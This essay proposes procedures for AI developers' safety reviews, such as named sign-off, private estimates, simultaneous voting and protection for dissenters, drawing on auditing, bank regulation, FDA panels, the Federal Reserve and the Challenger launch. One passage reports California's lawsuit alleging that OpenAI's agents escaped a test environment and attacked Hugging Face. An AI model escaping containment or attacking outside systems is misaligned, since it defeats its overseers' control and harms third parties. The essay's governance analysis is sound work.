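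The BMJ's researchers favoured signed reviews anyway, arguing that authors deserve to know who is judging them. That argument is good in science but weaker at an AI developer, where the people with the most at stake are outside the company.

### Audit partners in Britain and America

Auditors also resemble safety reviewers in that they are paid and can't easily turn the work down. A partner at an accounting firm leads each company's audit, but for a long time investors usually saw only the firm's name.

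Britain began requiring audit partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found signs of better audits in the first year. Companies had fewer abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that can indicate manipulated profits, and auditors qualified their reports more often. Audit fees also rose.

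The United States introduced a weaker rule in 2017. Partners still sign only the firm's name, and the firm discloses the partner's name on a separate form filed with the audit regulator. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues (2019) examined the rule's first months and found little change that they could attribute to it.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Where the name appears | On the audit report, as a signature | On a form on the regulator's website |
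| When it appears | With the report | Up to 35 days after the report's first official filing |
| Audit quality in the first year | Several measures improved | No clear effect on eight of nine measures |
| Audit fees | Rose | Rose about 4% against one comparison group, but not against two others |

Researchers disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Cunningham and her co-authors first compared American companies with themselves a year earlier and found that some measures of audit quality had improved. Most of that apparent effect disappeared when they added companies the new rule should not have affected, such as those that already named the partner at shareholder meetings. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, concluded that the same rule had improved audits, but they relied on before-and-after comparisons.

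Method can't be the whole explanation, because Carcello and Li also compared British companies with similar ones abroad. (Chan Li worked on both studies, so the results don't come from rival research groups.) The British estimate was a fall of 0.041 in abnormal accruals. The American data were compatible with anything from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, so an effect as large as the British one seems unlikely in the United States.

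The two rules also differ in what partners must do. A British partner signs the judgment itself, and may hesitate before doing so, while an American partner's name goes on a form weeks later. American partners also had more to fear before the rule, from private lawsuits and from a regulator that inspects their work, so another reason for care may have changed little. Cunningham and colleagues could not tell which of these explanations was right. They also cite a study of the Netherlands, where partners sign and researchers found no substantial change in quality, so a signature isn't enough by itself. Britain's first year of signatures also came just after the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful.

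Higher fees could mean better work or more self-protection. Posner's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* reproduces an excerpt in which Carcello and Li cite an experiment from 2000. In that experiment, auditors who were held accountable broadened their checks, and their performance improved because they did different kinds of work, not more of the same. A named safety reviewer may find a problem by trying a new kind of attack, but if she runs the standard cyber test three times, she is probably protecting herself.

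If a developer wants naming the signer to affect the decision, the British arrangement is better. The person should sign the approval itself, before the model goes any further, because a list of names in a report two months later comes too late to make anyone hesitate.

### One person's name or the whole group's

Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld distinguished individual from collective accountability in *Managing Group Decision Making Processes* (1991), an experiment on groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to agree too readily. A safety group is collectively accountable if its members answer together for one recommendation, and individually accountable if each answers for her own part in it. The experiment is at most indirect evidence about AI developers, where members work together for years, but the distinction matters because a member who is only collectively accountable may never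 have to answer for her own part.

Suppose any member of a group could settle a doubt about a test by giving up a weekend, at a personal cost *c*. If nobody does, each member suffers blame worth *b*, which is ten times as bad. A reviewer working alone would give up her weekend. In a group of *n* people who decide independently, game theory predicts that each is tempted to leave it to the others, and that nobody does the check with probability (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). That is 1% for two people and about 7% for eight. In the group of eight, each member does the check only 28% of the time. (The numbers are invented, and real colleagues would usually talk to each other.)

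Giving the check to one named person closes this gap, but the others may then stop looking. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market* makes this argument about auditors. When only the firm's name is public, all its partners share the damage from a bad audit, so they have a reason to watch each other's work. When the public can blame one partner by name, the others have less to lose and so less reason to watch.

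A developer can combine individual and collective accountability. One reviewer could answer by name for the cyber tests and another for the malware filter, while the whole group answers for the recommendation. Everybody would know who had to do each check, and members would still have a reason to question a colleague's results. A developer could go further and publish how each member voted, a practice with which central banks have more experience.

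### Senior managers at British banks

British regulators link responsibilities to named people across a whole bank. Their Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and has three parts (National Law Review, *SM&CR Phase 2*, 2026). A regulator has to approve people for the most senior roles before they start. Banks certify each year that staff are fit for other roles in which they could cause significant harm. Nearly all staff must also follow basic rules of conduct.

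Each senior manager's statement of responsibilities sets out what that person answers for. If the bank breaks a rule in that part of the business, regulators can punish the manager, but only by showing that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the plan before it took effect. The duty is therefore a legal form of process accountability. It gives some protection against scapegoating, because a manager who took sensible precautions should not be punished even if the result was terrible.

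TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to make sure TSB's main supplier was ready. An AI executive could make a similar mistake by accepting an engineer's word that a monitoring system will work without asking what tests support it.

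The regime also makes it harder for managers to benefit from not knowing about problems. According to Travers Smith's *Reform Of The SMCR* (2026), under changes that regulators made in 2026, senior managers could be in breach if they don't take reasonable steps to ensure that their staff report internally anything the regulator needs to know. An AI executive under such a duty would risk breaching it by discouraging reviewers from reporting bad news.

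It is hard to say whether all this has made banks safer. The Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, and most of the firms it surveyed thought behaviour had improved. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, also relied largely on talking to firms for its 2019 review. Managers have a reason to praise a regime to the body that enforces it, and neither regulator had a similar group of banks outside the regime for comparison. The evaluations are stronger evidence that managers know their responsibilities than that they make better decisions.

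Regulators are now cutting the regime back. The FCA (2026) said in April that its first reforms would keep the principle of senior accountability while reducing costs. Among other changes, firms now have up to six months to tell the regulator about changes to statements of responsibilities, according to National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026). The regulator could therefore have the wrong person on record for months.

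On October 22, 2026, the two regulators proposed ending yearly certification for less senior staff. They would still approve chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs in advance, as Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports, but banks would only have to notify them of appointments to some other roles. Those include the head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). The consultations close in January 2027, and any new rules would take effect later that year.

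The proposals would keep the most demanding rules for the people at the top. The regulators' main aim is to save firms money, an estimated £2 billion over ten years, so the proposals don't prove that personal accountability fails lower down. The regulators also accept that a lighter regime may bring more risk.

### The European code and California's lawsuit

AI developers face a much looser version of this system in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025. Signatories agree to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: overseeing how the company manages them, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the process works.

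The code describes a division of responsibility that counts as compliance. A board committee or another independent body provides oversight. Executives who run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research, own those risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance. The developer describes its own division of responsibility in the safety framework it gives to the EU's AI Office.

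This should stop a company from telling the regulator that safety was everyone's job. Separating the monitoring executive from research also addresses the problem with OpenAI's reported merger of its safety and research management, though OpenAI could meet the standard by giving the monitoring role to someone else. But the code assigns responsibility to positions and committees, and doesn't require anyone to sign off on a particular release. If a developer breaks the underlying law, the EU fines the company. The code is therefore weaker than the British regime in the areas that would affect an individual most.

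Plaintiffs can name individuals in a lawsuit even if the company would prefer not to identify them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state named OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint also lists 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may name later. These placeholders are routine in California lawsuits and don't mean that the state plans to sue employees.

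The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about safety, and thereby became a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports an allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta blames "an internal culture" and wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims.

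OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem, which included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

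Florida chose differently in an earlier case over ChatGPT's alleged harms to the public. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a suit against both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. If such allegations reach court, a reviewer who put her warning in writing could be glad that her name was on it.

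### Whose name, and who gets to see it

Naming a reviewer can make her more lenient or more cautious, depending on who learns her name. In the first section's example, her penalty *b* for letting a harmful model through was nine times her penalty *d* for objecting to a harmless one, so she objected when she put the chance of harm above 10%. Suppose the company now names her to the model's builders, and their annoyance doubles *d*. Her threshold rises to about 18%. If the company instead names her to a regulator who cares mainly about disasters, *b* might double, which would lower her threshold to about 5%.

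| | Colleagues | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each major decision |
| Reviewers | Yes, within the review group | Yes, in confidence | Only if they choose |

Within the review group, colleagues need names so that they know whom to ask about a strange result. An earlier BMJ trial, which van Rooyen and colleagues describe in their 1999 paper, also found that giving a reviewer's name to the other reviewer of the same paper very slightly improved the named reviewer's review. The model's builders will often guess who reviewed it even if they aren't told, but the developer could send them criticism from the group as a whole, which would give a junior reviewer some protection.

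A regulator can use names without publishing them. It can ask the person who ran a test what happened, and it can notice if the same reviewer approves everything. But naming a reviewer to a regulator, or to any other audience, will improve her thinking only if she expects the audience to ask about her reasons and not just look for somebody to punish.

The public can do much less with a reviewer's name. Even investors, who had money at stake, seem to have paid little attention to the names of American audit partners. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms naming them came out. Most people couldn't judge whether a model is safe from a cyber specialist's name, but angry strangers could use it to write to the specialist after an incident.

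Reviewers also seem reluctant to be named. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) studied five journals that began to publish reviews. The change did not significantly reduce people's willingness to review, but only about 8% of reviewers chose to attach their names. A developer could therefore publish its reviewers' reasons and let the reviewers stay anonymous.

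Decision-makers have a weaker claim to privacy. They have the authority to say no, they receive the credit and usually the money when a launch succeeds, and the public already knows who most of them are. Naming the person who made a specific decision would still inform the public, since OpenAI's chief executive can delegate the decision and outsiders may not know who accepted the remaining risk in a particular model.

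Naming only the reviewers would be the worst arrangement, because an executive could point to their signatures after overruling half their conditions. One large accounting firm saw a similar problem in the American audit proposal. According to Posner, it suggested naming a member of the firm's leadership alongside the audit partner, so that readers wouldn't think the report was one person's work. An AI developer could have the decision-maker sign a statement listing any recommended conditions he rejected.

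No developer can promise reviewers that their names will stay inside the company. IBTimes UK reports that California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, a month before suing it, and an investigator can demand internal records that include reviewers' names. The company should explain this before anyone agrees to review a model. It should also promise in writing to pay reviewers' legal costs if they acted honestly, since a reviewer who fears large legal bills over an approval is unlikely to write down her doubts.

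## Running the review meeting and the vote

When several people review one model, each usually knows something the others don't. One may have run the cyber tests, another may have read the transcripts, and a third may remember why the last filter failed. A meeting helps if reviewers share what they know before the group makes a recommendation, but it does harm if they adopt a colleague's opinion and keep their own doubts to themselves.

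OpenAI doesn't publish how its Safety Advisory Group discusses or votes, and Anthropic has no standing group of this kind. The evidence comes mainly from laboratory groups, the US committee that sets interest rates, and the panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### Private judgments before the meeting

Suppose five reviewers have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. (All five are right in 17% of cases, exactly four in 36% and exactly three in 31%.) If the first reviewer announces her view and the other four copy it, the group is right only 70% of the time, the same as one reviewer alone.

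Two copiers are enough to cause this loss, because they give the first speaker three of the five votes. With one copier, the majority is right 78% of the time.

Copying also makes a vote look more convincing than it is. Five independent reviewers who all agree are right about 99% of the time, but if four of them copy the first, the group always agrees and is right only as often as the first reviewer, which is 70% of the time. A chief executive can't tell from a five-to-nothing vote whether the reviewers copied each other.

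Real groups will usually gain less from having more reviewers than this calculation suggests. Reviewers read the same reports and rely on the same tests, so if a test missed a problem, all five may miss it even if none of them copies another's judgment.

A developer can reduce copying among reviewers by having each of them write down a private judgment before the meeting. They could send these to a coordinator, a staff member who runs the meeting but doesn't vote. A probability is more useful than a yes or no, since two reviewers who would both approve a model might put the chance of serious misuse at 1% and 15%. The coordinator shouldn't show the numbers to the group, because people can copy a written number as easily as a spoken one, but can use them to see who has doubts and make sure the group hears the evidence behind them.

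Committing to a position early can lead to defensive bolstering, where a reviewer looks for reasons to justify her position instead of reconsidering it. Each reviewer should list the evidence on both sides before giving her number. Nobody she answers to should see the number, so that she can change it freely. These steps should avoid most of the problem, but this is an inference from Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger's experiment on political opinions.

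### Sharing the evidence

Suppose all five reviewers have seen the same three reassuring test results, and each has also noticed one worrying thing that nobody else knows about. If every item matters equally, each reviewer sees three reasons to release the model and one reason not to, but the group as a whole has three reasons to release it and five not to. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, meaning that the group's combined information favours one option while the part each member has favours another.

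Groups are bad at finding the best answer when the facts that support it are divided among their members. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided that candidate's advantages among the members, fewer than a quarter did, although each group still had all the facts between them.

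Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If *n* people know a fact and each has a chance *p* of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 20%, a fact that all five reviewers know has a 67% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 20% chance. So the group will mostly discuss what everyone already knew, even if nobody is hiding anything.

People also have social reasons to repeat what the group already knows. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of the FDA's advisory panels, cites research in which people who repeat shared information make each other feel competent. Someone with a new fact has to explain where it comes from and why it matters, and her colleagues have to work to follow her. An engineer needs little explanation to report that the model passed the standard cyber test, but if she says that it behaved oddly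 in eleven transcripts, she may have to spend ten minutes describing them to colleagues who want the meeting to end.

Groups seem to make better decisions when they have to answer for their reasoning. In *Motivated information processing and group decision-making*, Scholten, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2007) made some groups accountable for how they reached their decision. These groups felt a greater need for information, more often repeated facts that not all members had at the start, and more often chose the correct option. The researchers' analysis suggested that more systematic thinking produced the better decisions.

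This is more encouraging than the experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which individuals did not become more accurate when they explained their estimates. The two results can both be right, because an individual already has all her information, whereas a group has to get it out of its members, and accountability may mostly help with that. But the benefit may be smaller in a safety review. A hidden profile has a correct answer that becomes clear once people combine their facts, while safety evidence often doesn't settle the matter even when everyone has seen all of it.

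Scholten and colleagues also found that groups whose members began with different preferences gave more attention to information and made better decisions. A developer that picks five reviewers who all think the risks of AI are exaggerated, or five who all think a catastrophe is near, gives up this advantage.

Accountability can also spread influence more evenly. In the groupthink experiment by Kroon and colleagues, accountable groups found it harder to agree, more of their members tried to influence the decision, and they chose less risky options. Even groups held accountable collectively showed fewer signs of groupthink than groups with no accountability. Less risky decisions aren't always better, but difficulty agreeing is probably a good sign when members know different things.

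The meeting should begin with evidence. Each reviewer could report the facts she thinks her colleagues haven't seen, and nobody would say how she intends to vote until this round is over. The coordinator should ask only for facts that could change the recommendation, because accountable people tend to take irrelevant detail too seriously, as the experiment on students' grades showed.

A developer can check whether its review meetings improve on its reviewers' individual judgments. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Process gains in group decision making*, measured a group's potential by averaging the quality of its members' decisions before they talked. A developer could similarly record its reviewers' private estimates before a meeting and compare their accuracy with that of the group's later estimates, at least on questions whose answers soon become known.

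### Who speaks first

After reviewing the evidence, the reviewers discuss what to recommend, and a powerful person can do the most damage at this stage. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas, 2025) finds that the Federal Reserve chair's preferred policy passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. This doesn't prove that the others give in, since a chair may prefer a policy partly because he has listened to them. But in a safety review the decision-maker already has the final say, so he loses little by staying out of the discussion and questioning the group after it has voted.

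The order in which everyone else speaks also matters. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examines meetings from 1997 to 2005 in which an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices split its vote. Seating determined the speaking order, and members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at the same time.

This result is puzzling at first, because people who copy earlier speakers should seldom be in the minority. Early speakers may win over enough of the panel to form a majority, leaving a late speaker who disagrees with hardly anyone to persuade. The study covers only one panel, which isn't enough to settle the question. Still, drawing the speaking order at random for each meeting is easy and stops the same confident person from always going first.

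### Who is listening

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, unintentionally tested what happens when a private discussion becomes public. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress to be more open, the committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same with new ones. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

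Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Examining the discussion was important because votes hid most of the disagreement. In Greenspan's years, members formally dissented only about 7.5% of the time but disagreed about the interest rate in discussion roughly 30% of the time.

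Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the transcripts from about four years before to four years after the discovery. They separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members gave prepared views of the economy. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, so they had to speak more spontaneously.

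| Average change per member | Prepared views of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Up 10%, but could be chance | Up 30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | Down 16% |
| Questions | No clear change | Down 29% |
| Numbers mentioned | Up 53% | Up 45% |

Members seem to have prepared more and talked to each other less, but publicity may not explain all of the change. The Federal Reserve lightly edited its transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interruptions, and discussions of monetary policy may have been growing more technical anyway. Hansen and his co-authors therefore compared newer members with veterans who had about 20 more years of experience, since people with less of a reputation have more reason to worry about how they will look.

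The newer members changed more. In the policy discussion, their statements fell by an extra 34% of the earlier average and their questions by an extra 52%. In the prepared part, they used more numbers and raised a wider range of subjects. The subjects they chose also had somewhat more influence on what Greenspan and the others discussed later. The researchers concluded that better preparation probably outweighed the loss of open discussion, though they did not claim that interest rate decisions had improved.

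The evidence that publicity made members ask fewer questions is firmer than the evidence that it made them dissent less. Hansen and colleagues found no significant change in dissent on average. Newer members became about 3.5% more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a more detailed model of the language. They also found no significant difference between newer members and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent.

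OpenAI's advisory group resembles the Federal Open Market Committee under Alan Greenspan. Hansen and his co-authors describe that committee as working much like a group of advisers to Greenspan, who rarely if ever had to accept a policy he opposed. AI safety specialists may worry more about their reputations than central bankers do, because their field has few employers and a foolish remark could follow them between jobs. If a company promised to publish full transcripts of its safety meetings, reviewers would probably bring better notes and ask each other fewer questions.

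*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) offers an explanation for this kind of effect. In the model, committee members receive private information, talk and then vote. Some members have more accurate information than others, and all want outsiders to think they are competent. A reviewer who has only skimmed the cyber results could help by saying so and deferring to the colleague who ran the tests. But if outsiders are watching, admitting this makes her look less competent, so she may defend a poorly informed opinion instead.

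Fehrler and Hughes tested the model in a laboratory and found that transparency made groups worse at combining their information, in both discussion and voting. An earlier draft, *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation (And Why That May Be A Good Thing)*, reports that people's behaviour in discussion changed less than the theory predicted. It also reports that, in the model, transparency made a committee less likely to change the status quo by mistake, so it could be better than secrecy when such a mistake is very harmful.

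A developer might therefore want its reviewers to feel watched when the default is to refuse release, even though they would share less information. In a routine update, the default is to release and that benefit would disappear, so a developer would usually do better to keep the discussion private.

Keeping the meeting private also keeps reviewers from moving the discussion elsewhere. In the 1990s, the chairman of the Federal Reserve used to visit other governors one by one in the week before the committee met and tell them which way he was leaning. Reviewers at an AI developer share an office and a messaging system, so they could easily agree on a recommendation beforehand and then stage an orderly discussion for the record. Anyone left out of the earlier conversation would lose the chance to object while the recommendation could still change.

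### Appointing a devil's advocate

Many organisations try to prevent easy agreement by assigning someone to argue the other side. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared this with real disagreement. They found that groups produced more and better solutions with a person who sincerely held the minority view than with any of three kinds of appointed devil's advocate. In related work by Nemeth and other colleagues, a devil's advocate seemed to encourage people to think of more reasons for their original opinion.

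This makes sense. If a reviewer opposes a release only because it was her turn, her colleagues can answer her arguments without wondering whether she is right, and she has no reason to keep arguing after a few replies. But these experiments measured the ideas people produced, not whether they made correct decisions about something dangerous, so they are weak grounds for banning devil's advocates from safety reviews.

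A developer can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, but it can identify reviewers who already disagree. If one reviewer privately puts the chance of serious misuse at 15% and the others put it at 1%, the coordinator can ask her in confidence to explain her reasons early in the discussion. She must be free to decline, and the company must protect her if she accepts. If every estimate is low, an appointed critic is probably still worth having, as long as nobody treats the assigned criticism as proof that the group considered the other side.

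### Voting at the same moment

The FDA asks panels of outside experts for advice on its hardest decisions about drugs and medical devices. The panels discuss each product for most of a day and then vote on questions about it, such as whether it is safe. The votes don't bind the FDA. Until August 2007, the chair called on members one at a time to announce and explain their votes, so later voters heard what earlier ones had decided and why. Since then, all members have voted at the same time by pressing a button, and they reveal and explain their votes only after the count.

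The FDA made the change because it feared that members were following each other. Newham and Midjord (2018), in *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees*, studied more than 10,000 votes from before and after the change. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, they estimate that around half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Even those experts wouldn't always do so, since they would often agree with the earlier votes anyway. The estimate also depends on a statistical model of what each expert privately believed, which nobody could observe.

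*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016 and finds that the change affected the discussion as well as the vote. A quiet member could no longer wait for her colleagues to explain their votes before choosing her own, so she had to find out what they knew during the discussion. Members directed more of their questions to each other and shared the speaking time more equally. The panels also discussed a greater variety of information, as measured by software that estimates how widely the words range in meaning.

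| | Voting one after another | Voting at the same moment |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 45% | 26% |
| Questions addressed to another voting member | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| Drugs that panels recommended for approval | 67% | 72% |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn | 6 of 70 | 5 of 145 |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later received one | 14 of 43 | 6 of 68 |
| Drugs approved with a boxed warning that later needed a stronger one | 6 of 27 | 14 of 77 |

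(A boxed warning is the most serious safety warning that the FDA puts on a drug.)

After adjusting for differences in the products, questions and panels, the researchers found a smaller fall in unanimous votes, from about 45% to 32%. Wider discussion accounted for about half of that fall, so copying was probably only part of the problem with the old system.

The results for patients look impressive but are much less certain. All the panels changed on the same day, so no group kept the old system for comparison. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules around that time, although the main results on discussion and voting held up when the researchers controlled for this and looked only at the three years on either side. The dangers of drugs approved later had less time to emerge. After the researchers adjusted for that, only the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically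 clear.

An AI company's reviewers also differ from the FDA's experts, who come from outside, often serve temporarily and speak in public. Colleagues who meet every month may trade favours or vote in the way they think will get them promoted. Simultaneous voting might help them more than it helps the FDA's experts, because they have more to lose by disagreeing with a colleague, or it might help them less if everyone can guess the votes in advance. A developer should use it anyway, because it takes so little effort.

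Members can still influence each other when they vote simultaneously. Some FDA panels first tried simultaneous voting by show of hands, which let members look around before committing themselves. When a panel votes on several questions, members also learn from the first result how the others are likely to vote on the second. Reviewers should therefore vote electronically or on paper, and answer every question before the coordinator reveals any results.

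A developer also has to decide how many votes are enough for approval. The five independent reviewers in the earlier example are each right 70% of the time about both dangerous and harmless models. If three votes are enough, a dangerous model has a 16% chance of passing and a harmless one has an 84% chance. If the company requires four votes, these chances fall to 3% and 53%. The stricter rule stops most of the dangerous models that would have passed, but it also stops nearly half of the harmless ones. If the other four reviewers copy the first, a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing under either rule, so a stricter rule does not make up for a lack of independent votes.

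Whatever the rule, the decision-maker should see the full count. The FDA followed about 82% of its panels' majority recommendations, but 97% of the unanimous ones. If executives also trust unanimous advice more, a unanimous vote that came from reviewers copying each other could do more harm than an honest three-to-two split.

### Explaining the votes

Members of FDA advisory committees explain their votes aloud after the count, and their explanations go on the public record. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) discusses the reasons these votes stayed public, including the suspicion that experts might collude with drug companies. An AI developer could offer similar reassurance by showing individual votes to its board committee and embedded evaluators, without publishing them.

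Each reviewer should write their reasons before reading anyone else's. This gives the decision-maker five accounts of the evidence instead of one that the most fluent writer drafted and the others accepted. If someone's reasons contain an important fact that nobody mentioned in the discussion, the coordinator should reopen the meeting and hold a second vote.

Publicity can harm live discussion much more than it harms prepared reasons. Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee have typically spent one day in free discussion and a second day reading out prepared explanations of their positions. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and his co-authors approved of this because members do their thinking before the second day, and the prospect of publication can still make them prepare properly.

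### A procedure for a safety review

An AI developer that combines these methods should tell reviewers all the steps, including who will read what, before they see the evidence.

| Step | Who sees it, and when | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer lists the evidence on both sides, then gives a probability | The coordinator only; researchers may use it later without names | Weak. The danger of copying is clear, but nobody has shown that this step improves safety reviews |
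| Each reviewer reports facts that the others may not know | The review group, at the meeting | Good that groups neglect such facts; weaker that a special round solves the problem |
| Reviewers discuss the recommendation without the decision-maker | The review group; no transcript | Fairly good that publicity reduces questions; the rest is inference from central banking |
| A reviewer with real doubts speaks early, if she agrees to | The review group | Weak. The experiments measured ideas and not decisions |
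| Everyone votes on all the questions at the same moment | The group at once; the decision-maker sees the count before deciding; the board committee and embedded evaluators see individual votes | Good for votes and discussion; weak for later harm |
| Each reviewer writes her reasons separately | The decision-maker, board committee and embedded evaluators, before the decision | Indirect. Publicity improved preparation at the Federal Reserve |

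Embedded evaluators do not attend the discussion, so that reviewers can voice half-formed thoughts without outsiders listening. Evaluators could notice pressure there that never appears in writing, but they can learn most of what they need by reading the votes and reasons and then questioning individual reviewers. A company could invite them to a few meetings as a trial and check whether reviewers ask each other fewer questions when they are present.

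The whole procedure would take most of a day. A group with only an evening could skip the private probability estimates and the search for a sincere critic, but it should keep the round in which reviewers share facts the others don't have, and the simultaneous vote. Five reviewers can complete those two steps in an hour.

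## Handling objections and protecting those who raise them

Sometimes one reviewer opposes a release that everyone else supports, or an engineer outside the review group notices something the reviewers missed. An objection is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the release, and people may not object if they fear for their jobs. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers objected clearly and in time, but the officials in charge never heard about their objections.

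### The call on the eve of the Challenger launch

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. Hot gas that got past the O-rings could destroy the shuttle. On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later compared the problem to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

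According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the Thiokol engineers described their concern at 5:45 p.m. in a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Judson Lovingood of Marshall thought Thiokol wanted to delay the launch, and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

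A longer call began at 8:45. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy of Marshall said the recommendation appalled him, but he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, also challenged the engineers' reasoning. He later acknowledged he might have complained about having to wait until April to launch.

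Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then decided to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room ever spoke in favour of launching.

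When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly believed that managers had a right to overrule him and that he had done all he could. At the launch site, Thiokol's representative Allan McDonald kept arguing for a delay. Mulloy and Reinartz then phoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings.

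Aldrich therefore never learned of the objection. Neither did NASA's space flight head Jesse Moore, launch director Gene Thomas, or the director of the Kennedy Space Center. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at about 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and then settled it, and he saw Kilminster's signed recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53 degrees if he had had the engineers' information.

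Thiokol's managers changed their minds partly because the burden of proof had moved. Contractors normally had to convince NASA that their equipment was ready. Lund testified that Thiokol found itself trying to prove that evening that the equipment would fail, and that he realised only days later that the roles had switched. They could not prove it, because gas had got past the O-rings on a flight at 75°F as well as on the one at 53°F, and when someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he had no data to do so.

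When the evidence is ambiguous, the burden of proof alone can decide the outcome. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model's monitoring system will fail. The release goes ahead if she has to be 95% sure that the system will fail before she can stop it, but not if the people who want the release have to show with 95% confidence that the system will work.

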